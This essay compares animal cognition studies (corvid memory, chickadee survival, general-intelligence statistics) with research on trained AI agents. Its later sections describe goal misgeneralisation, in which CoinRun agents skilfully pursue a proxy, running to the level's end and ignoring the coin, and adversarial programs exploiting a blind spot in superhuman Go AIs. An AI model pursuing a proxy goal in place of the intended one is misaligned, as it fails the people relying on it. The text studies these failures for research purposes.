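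### Memory for places and for colours

Balda and Kamil's *Linking Life Zones, Life History Traits, Ecology, and Spatial Cognition* compares four species of the crow family that live around the San Francisco Peaks in Arizona. In winter, Clark's nutcrackers and pinyon jays depend heavily on pine seeds they buried in autumn. Western scrub-jays and Mexican jays live lower down, where winters are milder, and depend much less on stored seeds. Balda and Kamil predicted that the first two species would remember places better. In a room full of sand-filled holes, nutcrackers and pinyon jays found their own caches more accurately after a week than scrub-jays did. They also did better than both other species on a task that didn't involve their own caches, in which a bird emptied four holes and, five minutes later, had to avoid those holes and dig in four new ones.

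But nutcrackers and pinyon jays might simply be better at laboratory tests, so Olson and colleagues (1995) tested the four species on colours as well as places in *Performance of 4 Seed-Caching Corvid Species in Operant Tests*. A bird saw a red or green spot on a screen and pecked it, then went to the back of the chamber to peck a yellow light. When it returned, the screen showed both colours, and it got food for choosing the colour that had not appeared before it left. The same birds then did an almost identical task in which the spots differed only in location.

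Once the birds had learned a task, the experimenters added a delay before the choice. The delay grew by 0.1 seconds after each correct answer and shrank by 0.2 seconds after each mistake. Two correct answers offset one mistake, so the delay levels off where the bird is right two-thirds of the time. A longer delay at that point indicates a better memory.

The species did not differ significantly in their memory for colours, but nutcrackers were far better than the other three at remembering locations. Balda and Kamil argue that general intelligence, or ease with laboratory life, would have produced the same ranking on both tasks. The argument is good because both tasks used the same birds and equipment, and only what the birds had to remember changed.

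The results fit the hypothesis about stored food less well. Pinyon jays also depend on their caches, yet they remembered locations on the screen no better than scrub-jays or Mexican jays did. Gould-Beierle (2000), in *A comparison of four corvid species*, found yet another order. Pinyon jays and scrub-jays did better in her maze than nutcrackers did, and better than jackdaws, which don't store food. The evidence that these species have no single ranking is therefore stronger than the evidence that dependence on stored food explains where each one excels.

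Nutcrackers' skill may be even narrower than memory for places. In another experiment that Balda and Kamil describe, one bird watched from a cage while another hid seeds, and a day later each had a chance to find them. Among pinyon jays and Mexican jays, which live in flocks, the watchers found the seeds as accurately as the birds that had hidden them. Nutcrackers were the most accurate of the three species at finding their own seeds but could not accurately find seeds they had only seen another nutcracker hide.

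Brain damage can also impair memory for places while leaving other kinds of memory intact. *Adaptive specialisations of memory in birds* (Sherry, 1999) describes chickadees (small North American relatives of the great tit) that learned which six of 72 holes always contained food. Other chickadees learned to look for a card of a certain colour, which marked a different set of six holes each time. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, made the first group much worse at its task but did not affect the second group's performance. Tests of memory for locations and colours gave similar results in juncos and pigeons, which don't store food, so a partly separate memory for places is not unique to birds that do.

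Sherry suggests that a single memory system would face incompatible demands. To find one particular nut, for example, a squirrel has to remember details that it should ignore when learning what wormy nuts smell like in general.

Direct comparisons of food-storing and non-storing species have been less clear. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* calls the early results equivocal and warns that bodily differences between species can affect their scores. Storing species often have a larger hippocampus, partly because the hippocampus of a food-storing bird grows as the bird gains experience of storing food (*Adding the neuro to cognition*).

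### Chickadees that live longer

Comparing individuals of one species avoids many of these problems. Mountain chickadees hide tens of thousands of food items each autumn and need them to survive the winter. *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees* (Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues, 2024) tested 227 wild mountain chickadees in the Sierra Nevada with groups of eight feeders. Each bird wore an electronic tag that opened only one feeder, and the researchers counted how many wrong feeders it tried before the right one. A bird that had learned nothing would make 3.5 errors on average, and every bird averaged fewer over its first 20 visits.

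After four days, the researchers assigned each bird a new feeder. This second task, called reversal learning, is a common test of flexibility because the animal must stop going to a place where it used to find a reward.

Birds that made fewer errors on the first task lived longer. The statistical model predicts an average life of 3.1 years for the best performers and 1.2 years for the worst. The link was somewhat weaker but still present among the 178 birds that had survived their first winter (p = 0.015 for the first 20 visits). Scores on the reversal task did not significantly predict how long a bird lived (p = 0.36). Among the 207 birds with scores on both tasks, there was no detectable relationship between the two scores (p = 0.74).

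Extra food from the feeders doesn't explain the longer lives, because every bird got a seed on each trial, however many mistakes it made first, and good learners did not complete more trials. Good general health could make a bird both learn faster and live longer, but then it should have improved the reversal scores too. Those scores probably measure something, rather than being mostly noise, which would correlate with nothing. In an earlier study included in *The causes and consequences of complex behavioral trait variation* (Sonnenberg, 2024), adults did better than first-year birds on both tasks.

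That study also found that first-year birds still alive the next winter had done better on the spatial task than those that had died. Birds tested in both years did not improve, which suggests that adults do better mainly because many of the poor learners have died. Thornton and Boogert, in *Animal Cognition*, note that reversal scores did not predict which birds survived. The adults' advantage on the reversal task therefore remains unexplained, which is a problem for the view that winter selects only for spatial memory.

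Being good at one task can even make an animal worse at another. A bird that remembers an old feeder well might find it harder to abandon. *Great tits who remember more accurately have difficulty forgetting* (2021) reports such a trade-off in a species that doesn't store food. The researchers showed each bird which of three trees held food, tested its memory, then moved the food and counted how often the bird returned to the old tree. The chickadees' two scores show neither this kind of trade-off nor a common ability.

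### How researchers extract a common factor

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g*, accounted for much of this pattern. Researchers now look for a similar factor in animals.

Researchers give several tests to many animals of one species and rescale the scores so that each test has a variance of 1. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of tests. Next, they often use principal component analysis, whose first component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most from one animal to another. If every test has a positive weight in this component, animals with high values tend to do well on all the tests, and researchers often interpret the component as *g*, a general intelligence factor.

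Suppose there are three tests, each with a variance of 1, and each pair correlates at 0.2. The first component then weights the three scores equally. The variance of their sum is 3 plus 6 × 0.2 (each of the three pairs counts twice), or 4.2. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, so we divide 4.2 by 3, which gives 1.4. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the first component accounts for 1.4/3, or 47%, of the total.

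That sounds like a lot, but if the tests were completely unrelated, any component would account for 1/3 of the variance, or 33%. With k tests that all correlate at r, the share is

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

| Number of tests | All unrelated | All correlate at 0.2 | All correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 47% | 67% |
| 6 | 17% | 33% | 58% |
| 10 | 10% | 28% | 55% |

*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (2023) says the usual sign of *g* is a factor that explains more than 30% of the variance. Three unrelated tests would meet that standard if their weights on the factor all happened to be positive, but ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.2 would not.

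Small samples make the problem worse because the analysis captures whatever varies most, including chance patterns. With two unrelated tests and 20 animals, the correlation will differ from zero by about 0.18 on average, so the first component will account for about 59% of the variance instead of 50%. The average correlation between tests, reported with its margin of error, is more informative.

### How strongly one skill predicts another

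*How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?* (Poirier et al., 2020) combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tests and found an average of 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. The average is probably above zero, but it is small. At that level, one score accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. If scores follow a bell curve, an animal in the top half on one test has a 56% chance of being in the top half on the other, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated.

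The link between performance on different tasks is stronger in people. The human *g* factor accounts for about half of the variance in performance, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024). With ten tests, this would require an average correlation of about 0.44 between tests, so someone in the top half on one test would have a 65% chance of being in the top half on another.

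The true correlation between animals' abilities may be higher than 0.185, because unreliable tests weaken correlations. If animals' scores on each of two tests correlate at only 0.5 when the test is repeated, then abilities that correlate at 0.37 will produce scores that correlate at about 0.185. But anything else that helps an animal on both tests, such as hunger, will raise the correlation.

The average also covers quite different results, including Flaim and Blaisdell's on pigeons. *General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) found that a general factor explained a small part of the variation on each task among cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey. Thornton and Boogert write that Australian magpies with the best spatial memory also did well on other tests, and that high-scoring females reproduced more successfully. They think selection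 may sometimes favour a whole set of abilities together. *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* (Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues, 2024) added a test in which magpies had to learn the location of food by watching another bird. Scores on the non-social tests grouped together, but scores on this test formed a separate component.

That result is tentative, but it shows how much the choice of tests matters. Similar tests produce a common factor more easily than varied ones. The chickadees' two tasks, by contrast, used the same feeders within days of each other, so a common ability had a good chance of showing up.

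### What a common factor would mean

Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, reviewed the evidence and found it consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They said researchers still need to check whether a factor extracted from test scores measures general intelligence. They see the mind as a mixture of specialised skills, some of which develop more or less automatically and others that the animal learns.

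Some critics objected to inferring a mental ability from correlations. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) call general intelligence a statistical abstraction that doesn't explain how the underlying processes work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) make a similar point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*.

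A small example supports them. Suppose each of three tests draws equally on ten small, independent abilities. Any two tests share two abilities, but no ability contributes to all three. Each pair of tests will then correlate at 2/10, or 0.2, and the first component will account for 47% of the variance, as in the earlier case. That component would look like a general factor, although there is none. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument about human tests in 1916.

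By this argument, correlations alone can't establish that animals have a common ability, though they might still have one. Researchers would need other evidence, such as training or brain damage that changes performance on many unrelated tasks at once. Separate memory systems in the brain don't rule out a common factor either. Good nutrition might improve an animal's memory for both places and colours, even if different parts of its brain handle them.

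Hauser (2017), in *Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings*, argues that Burkart and colleagues set up a false choice between specialised and general minds. He also rejects their premise that people regard specialised systems as inflexible. His objections seem fair, since a bird's specialised memory for its food caches can still adjust when the bird learns that one kind of food now spoils.

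A general factor is also different from general intelligence in the sense used here, the ability to reach many different goals in many settings. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population and doesn't measure how general any one individual is. For example, the healthier digger wasps in a population might dig, hunt and carry prey faster than the others. This would produce a strong common factor, even if none of the wasps could do anything outside the usual routine. Conversely, if the members of a species could all learn almost anything and differed only in small, unrelated ways, their scores would show no common factor.

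### Differences between species

We also can't infer from correlations within a species whether species that do well at one task do well at others. Suppose two animals of one species score 1 and 3 on a memory test, and 3 and 1 on a puzzle. Two animals of another species score 6 and 8 on the memory test, and 8 and 6 on the puzzle. Within each species, the animal with the better memory is worse at the puzzle. But the first species averages 2 on both tests and the second averages 7, so comparing the species would suggest that the two skills go together.

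The best-known comparison of many species is *The evolution of self-control*, by MacLean and colleagues (2014), who gave two tests to 567 animals from 36 species. In one test, an animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. It then faced a transparent cylinder and had to go round to the open end instead of reaching straight for the food it could see. In the other test, an animal found food several times in one container, then watched a person move the food to another, and had to resist returning to the first.

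Species with larger brains tended to do better, and absolute brain size predicted performance better than brain size relative to the body. Among primates, species with more varied diets also did better, while the size of their social groups made no clear difference. These results are useful evidence about how self-control may vary across species, but weak evidence for an ability shared across different kinds of task, because both tests were meant to measure self-control and neither covered other abilities, such as memory for places.

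The second test may also favour animals that are good at following human hands. In *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?*, Jelbert and colleagues (2016) trained some New Caledonian crows to track food that a person moved, and gave others unrelated training. The first group was more likely to pass the test afterwards. A crow that fails may therefore have plenty of self-control but not know where the food went.

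### Hunger, boldness and the choice of test

An animal's test score depends on more than the ability the test is meant to measure. The animal may not be hungry, may be afraid of the apparatus, or may have trouble telling two colours apart. When such a factor affects several tests, it can make their scores correlate even if the tests don't measure a common ability. For example, if boldness correlates at 0.45 with each score, two otherwise unrelated tests will correlate at about 0.2 (0.45 × 0.45), slightly more than Poirier and colleagues' average correlation.

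Good designs reduce this risk. The wild chickadees had at least a month to get used to the feeders before the tests began, and only had to land on a perch to get food. Welklin and colleagues say a colour test would have been a useful further control, but practical constraints prevented one. If scores on that test had not predicted lifespan either, there would have been a stronger case that spatial memory in particular matters.

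It is harder to make a test equally fair when the animals belong to different species. The psychologist Euan Macphail proposed that non-human vertebrates might not differ in intelligence at all, and that their scores differ because tests suit some species better than others. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, largely agree that there are no differences in kind. They accept differences of degree, but think these consist mainly in how carefully an experimenter has to adapt the conditions to the species. Nutcrackers' excellent memory for locations on a screen is hard to explain this way, because the same conditions gave them no advantage with colours.

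Even with fair tests, researchers would still have to decide which abilities to test. Brodin (2025), in *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae*, describes most species in the tit family as specialists in spatial memory. The great tit, which doesn't hoard, is especially innovative and good at learning by watching others, and people call it the "smartest among tits". A different species would probably rank first if the test were finding buried seeds after a month.

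## What do agents trained on a single objective learn?

Researchers can train an artificial agent on a single objective and nothing else, whereas they can't raise a squirrel whose only experience is burying nuts. They can then change the agent's surroundings one feature at a time and inspect every number inside it. Trained agents are therefore useful for testing what success at one task reveals about range, world models and goals.

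### Supplied rules and learned models

AlphaZero, a program that the company DeepMind presented in 2017, plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). Like Deep Blue, it looks ahead using rules that its programmers supplied, but it learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of the result from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Training repeats three steps:

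1. The program tries out many continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves it has rarely tried.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search tried each one.
3. After the game, training shifts the network's probabilities towards the search's choices, and its estimates towards the actual result.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search tries that move 60% of the time. Training raises the network's probability towards 60%, so the next search starts from a better guess.

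In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish 28 times and drew the other 72, and it beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Silver and colleagues used the same algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, with almost the same settings, but trained a separate network for each. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Chollet distinguishes between a learning system and the skill programs it produces. Here, the learning algorithm is fairly general across board games, but the chess player it produces is about as narrow as Deep Blue.

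MuZero, which DeepMind presented two years later, has to learn how each game works. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three learned parts. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers, called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs the next hidden state and any immediate reward. The third takes a hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of future reward. MuZero can then search using only hidden states. Training runs the model five steps along games MuZero has actually played, and corrects its predicted rewards, action probabilities and estimates of future reward. The hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board, so the model can leave out anything that doesn't help with those predictions, such as the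 colour of the background.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with random play counted as zero. In Go, searching with its learned model worked as well as searching with the true rules, even at ten seconds per move, compared with about a tenth of a second in training.

Both programs have excellent models of very small worlds. AlphaZero's rules correctly predict the board after any legal chess move and nothing else. MuZero's model may be narrower still, because training shaped it around one objective. Suppose chess changed so that the first player to lose all their pieces won. AlphaZero would only need to learn new judgements, because its rules would still give the right position after each move. MuZero's hidden states, however, might lack the information it needed for the new objective.

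Even for the objective an agent was trained on, its learned model may be reliable only for actions the agent is likely to take. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 80 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft or play the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that the model predicted for short sequences of actions with the true ones. The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence, the worse the prediction tended to be. MuZero normally avoids much of this error because its network steers the search towards actions the agent would probably take anyway. When He and colleagues removed both this guidance and the network's estimates of future reward, search with the learned model failed completely in the landing task and in Breakout. These were small agents on simple tasks, so the results may not carry over to the Go player.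 But they suggest that a model can support excellent play without being much help in planning different behaviour.

MuZero might also fail a version of the devalued lever test. It searches a limited number of steps ahead and then relies on stored estimates, like the habit learner in the digging example. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) considers a case where the reward in one place changes and the agent gets new experience only near that place. MuZero's targets for updating its estimates elsewhere stay the same, so from farther away it can still act from habit and head for something that has lost its value.

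### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on many different levels but always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no other reward. When the coin was in a random place instead, the agents still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

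Goal misgeneralisation is the competent pursuit, in a new setting, of something other than the goal that training was meant to instil. It differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues tested whether an agent's path through a small grid was better explained by its heading for a particular square or by an arbitrary rule that assigned a move to each square. The goal-seeking explanation had a probability above 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to where the goal used to be, but 7% for one that had memorised a single route and got lost from a new starting point.

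Raw scores can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way collected the randomly placed coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies in the path of anything moving right. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it reached the far wall and jumped against it indefinitely, with the coin in plain view behind it.

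The agent's real goal may not have been simply to reach the end of the level. Such agents have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and that a coin made no discernible difference to them. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic rated highly, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead, it went through and kept moving right all 114 times. No single goal fits both the actor and the critic, although they worked well together in ordinary levels.

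Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, later found signs that the internal state of CoinRun agents doesn't represent the coin. If so, these agents go to the end of the level without noticing the coin, rather than noticing it and choosing the end instead, because they have never needed to tell the coin apart from the scenery.

A little variety in training can help agents learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in the level. *CoinRun*, subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*, describes a different training method that raised the share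 of coins collected to 65%. That is only about 10 percentage points above the baseline agent, so "solving" seems too strong.

Developers can add the right variety to training only if they know which cues might stop occurring together. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze. When it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not determined whether colour or shape mattered.

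### Easier games and lower scores

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on modified Atari games. They mostly made changes that should leave a game as easy as before or make it easier, so that a lower score would not simply reflect a harder game. They altered the games' memory while the games were running so that, for example, enemies disappeared or objects changed colour. Each agent had trained for 200 million frames on the original game but not on the modified version.

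In Pong, two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can infer the ball's height from the opponent's position. In the altered version, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. This makes the opponent easier to beat, but also removes the cue to the ball's height. DQN, PPO and IMPALA in the table are standard training methods published between 2015 and 2018.

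| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: the player's boxer is red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all the bricks are red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Star Gunner: some enemies stay still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 |

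The Pong result was hard to foresee from the usual check on what an agent attends to, which maps the parts of the screen that most influence it. The PPO agent's maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would hope, but didn't show how the agent was using the opponent's paddle.

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her. Players get points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. When the enemies were removed, the way to the joey was safe, but the agents scored almost nothing. Part of the drop was unavoidable because there were no monkeys to punch. But players could still get points for collecting fruit and reaching the joey, and people's scores went up.

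About 130 people each played one of 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Their average scores were higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two, including one where the change added police cars to chase the player. IMPALA, the most robust of the standard agents overall, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

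This comparison isn't entirely even. People could adapt during their 15 minutes with the new version, while the agents' networks were frozen. People also had years of experience with objects and knew that a boxer in a red shirt is still a boxer. Because they were amateurs with modest scores, they had more room to improve. The experiment doesn't show whether people would learn faster or slower than an agent allowed to retrain.

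"Not even close to human intelligence" is also a broad title for a test of agents that each learned one Atari game, mostly by methods that were several years old. Some changes in the table barely hurt performance or greatly improved it, and IMPALA's average across the altered games was still above that of human experts. The results do show that a high score in the original game is poor evidence that an agent has learned the rules a person would assume it has. A system that explicitly tracks objects coped better with new colours but still lost points when the gameplay changed.

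The Pong agent failed because it apparently could no longer position its paddle correctly. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but used it to reach a place that was no longer useful.

### A blind spot in superhuman Go programs

Self-play can leave a program with exploitable weaknesses, even though the program learns by exploiting the weaknesses of an opponent that keeps improving. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary trained only on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position but could not see the network's internal settings. Using less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, it learned to win more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

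The adversary is weak enough at Go that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that KataGo badly misjudges. Since KataGo beats professionals, these players can't be ranked on a single scale of strength. Human experts learned the same strategy and used it to beat several other superhuman programs, so the weakness isn't unique to KataGo.

KataGo's defeat also shows that an agent with an accurate world model can still make bad decisions if it misjudges the outcomes it predicts. KataGo searches ahead using the correct rules, so it can predict exactly what any sequence of moves will do to the board. But it can't examine every sequence, and it relies on its network to suggest moves and judge the positions it reaches. More searching helped only partly. The adversary won 96% of games against a version that examined 4,096 positions per move,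 and still won 72% against a version of similar strength that examined ten million.

Wang and colleagues reported that the core weakness remained after KataGo trained against their attack. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different type of network. Some protected against known attacks, but none held up against a newly trained adversary, and most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the original. So retraining fixed particular versions of the mistake without teaching the programs whatever a person grasps from a few examples.

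A human champion may have blind spots too, but nobody can look for them by playing millions of games against a champion who never learns from the games. Wang's method is an unusually severe test, and a program could fail it while being extremely reliable against ordinary opponents. Still, no human player who lost this way would keep losing to the same strategy game after game, as a frozen program does.

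### Finding a board inside a network

These tests measure only behaviour, so they can't show whether a successful agent has a world model. Researchers can sometimes find out by examining the agent's internal workings.

The best-known case uses Othello, in which two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li and colleagues trained a language model only on sequences of Othello moves. It never received the rules or a picture of the board, but it learned to continue games with nearly always legal moves. It could have done this by learning statistical patterns in the sequences or by keeping track of the discs on the board.

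*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the question with the analogy of a bird that hears people playing Othello and starts calling out legal moves. If the players then found two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matched their current game, they would conclude that the bird was keeping track of the board.

Probing tests whether the state of the board can be read from inside the network. Researchers record the network's internal numbers, called activations, while it processes many games. They then train a separate program, the probe, to predict from these activations whether a certain square is black, white or empty, and test it on games that weren't used to train it. Li and colleagues used one probe for each of the 64 squares and could recover the board accurately.

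A successful probe proves that the activations contain information about the board, but not that the network uses it. A flexible probe may also compute much of the board position itself, since the moves played so far fully determine the board and a sufficiently powerful program could reconstruct it from any complete record of them. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, especially linear ones, which only compute a weighted sum of the activations.

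At first, linear probes did worse than more complicated ones, which suggested that the network stored the board in a nonlinear form. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes worked when they looked for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. To work out a disc's colour, a probe must also take into account whose turn it is, because "mine" means black on Black's turn and white on White's. No weighted sum of those two facts gives the colour, so a linear probe can't combine them. When a probe fails, it may only be because the researchers looked for the wrong categories.

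Intervention tests whether the network uses the information the probe has found. Suppose two activations, a and b, carry information about one square. The disc is "mine" when a − b is positive and "yours" when it is negative. If a is 3 and b is 1, an experimenter can swap the two values, which makes a − b negative, and let the network continue with everything else unchanged. If the network relies on this information, it should now predict moves that are legal on the altered board, even though the game it received does not produce that board. If the network does not use the information, the edit should make no difference.

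Li's network did change its moves to suit the altered boards, and Nanda and colleagues got the same effect with simple additions and subtractions like these. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes the interventions to confirm that the board representation plays a causal role. This seems right for the predictions the researchers tested. An intervention doesn't show that the network tracks the board equally well in unusual games, or that it looks ahead. A failed intervention would also be hard to interpret, because an edit can produce a combination of activations that never occurs naturally.

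Some doubts about the probes remain. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on an Othello network with a single layer. Such a shallow network has little opportunity to replay the game move by move, so perhaps much of the board can be guessed from fairly simple patterns. However, *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) used another method on several language models to check whether the original evidence was an effect of probing, and again found support for an internal board. In some cases the models' representations could be matched to the right positions on a board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples. Together with the interventions, this makes it likely that at least the larger networks track the board.

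An Othello network of this kind has a world model but nothing like a goal of winning, because it is trained to predict legal moves, regardless of whether they win or lose the game.

### Plans without a supplied model

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned the game by model-free training. Its designers had given it neither the rules nor a separate model for predicting what would happen.

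Bush and colleagues used probes to look for concepts useful for planning, then examined how plans formed inside the network. Altering these plans changed the agent's behaviour. The plans seemed to develop like a search running forwards from the start and backwards from the goal at the same time. They appeared in training at about the time the agent began to benefit from extra computing time before moving, as one would expect of a planner.

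"Model-free" is therefore a better description of how an agent was trained than of how it chooses actions. An agent can learn to plan from reward alone if planning is the best way to get the reward. An agent trained with search also seems able to learn to act well without it. By the end of training, MuZero played Atari games well even when it took the first action its network suggested, without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of the search.

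The Sokoban result is good evidence that the agent plans towards a fixed goal. It doesn't show that the agent could plan for a different one, such as pushing the boxes as far from the marked squares as possible. For that, its internal plans would have to depend on a goal that could be changed separately, and nothing in its training favoured developing such a goal.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

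An agent can also make accurate predictions without the world model that a person would use. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the paths of planets very accurately. They then asked whether it had learned Newton's law of gravitation, which says that the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

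Vafa and colleagues tested the trained network with what they call an inductive bias probe, in which they gave it a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it generalised. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should be able to predict the forces on planets correctly from only a few examples, but this one could not. When they searched for a formula that described its force predictions, the one they found made no physical sense.

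Someone could predict orbits without knowing about forces. Planets move in ellipses, and Johannes Kepler found that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the sun. A planet four times as far from the sun as the Earth therefore takes eight years to go round (4³ = 64 = 8²). Those regularities are enough to continue any ordinary orbit, but not to predict what would happen if the sun's mass suddenly doubled, which training on ordinary orbits never requires. With Newton's law, one can work out that a planet in a circular orbit with a one-year period would fall to a third of its original distance, swing back out and complete each new orbit in about 141 days.

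The Othello network, by contrast, could hardly predict legal moves well in long, varied games without information about the board. This may be why researchers found a representation of the board in one network but no sensible force law in the other. The comparison isn't exact, because probing tests whether information is present, while Vafa's method tests whether the network relies on it when learning something new. A network might contain something close to Newton's law in a form that a few examples fail to bring out. But whether a network relies on the information is probably more relevant to judging how general it is. Vafa and colleagues also found that networks that scored better on their test did better when they learned other tasks that depended on the same underlying model.

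### Training compared with natural selection

The CoinRun agent is much like the isolation-reared squirrels that made burying movements on a bare floor. Both act on cues that used to accompany success. The coin was always at the right-hand end during the agent's training. Where squirrels evolved, an object that felt like a nut was usually worth storing and the ground was usually soft enough to dig. In a new setting, the behaviour can continue even when the agent doesn't get the coin and the squirrel doesn't hide the nut. An observer who saw only the familiar setting could easily conclude that the agent wants the coin and the squirrel wants the nut hidden.

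Neither case requires an inner representation of a goal. Langosco and colleagues note that goal misgeneralisation can occur even if the agent has not learned to search for ways to achieve something. A rule such as "go right, and jump over anything in the way" would explain much of what the CoinRun agent does, just as a few rules explain much of what a digger wasp does at her burrow.

Langosco and colleagues also compare training with evolution. Evolution favours whatever leaves more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have. Such substitutes are often simpler to pursue than the original objective, or provide more frequent feedback. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that an agent with limited experience or computing power can do better on the original objective when it learns to pursue a substitute. A squirrel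 that had to learn the value of storing food from its effect on winter survival would get feedback only once a year, and the first bad result might kill it. It therefore makes sense for squirrels to inherit an urge to bury nut-like objects.

The analogy has limits, because selection and training produce behaviour in different ways. Reinforcement learning of the kind used for CoinRun estimates how changing each of the network's adjustable numbers would affect its reward, then changes them all slightly in the better direction, many thousands of times. In evolution, mutations arise without regard to what would help, and they spread or disappear depending on how well whole animals reproduce.

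As a rough calculation, suppose an agent that always runs to the end of the level gets the coin in 55% of levels where the coin is placed randomly, while an agent that seeks the coin always gets it. If every training level has the coin at the end, both earn the same reward, so what the agent learns depends on which behaviour is easier to learn. If 2% of levels have a random coin, the coin-seeker earns 0.9% more (0.02 × 0.45). Roughly this mixture greatly improved Langosco's agents. In a simple model of selection, a gene that gave squirrels 0.9% more offspring would need about 500 generations to spread from 1% of the population to half of it, and it might well die out by chance while it was still rare.

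Neither selection nor training acts on differences that never affect the outcome. Few wild squirrels can have tried to bury nuts in a hard floor, so selection had little opportunity to favour those that noticed the nut was still visible.

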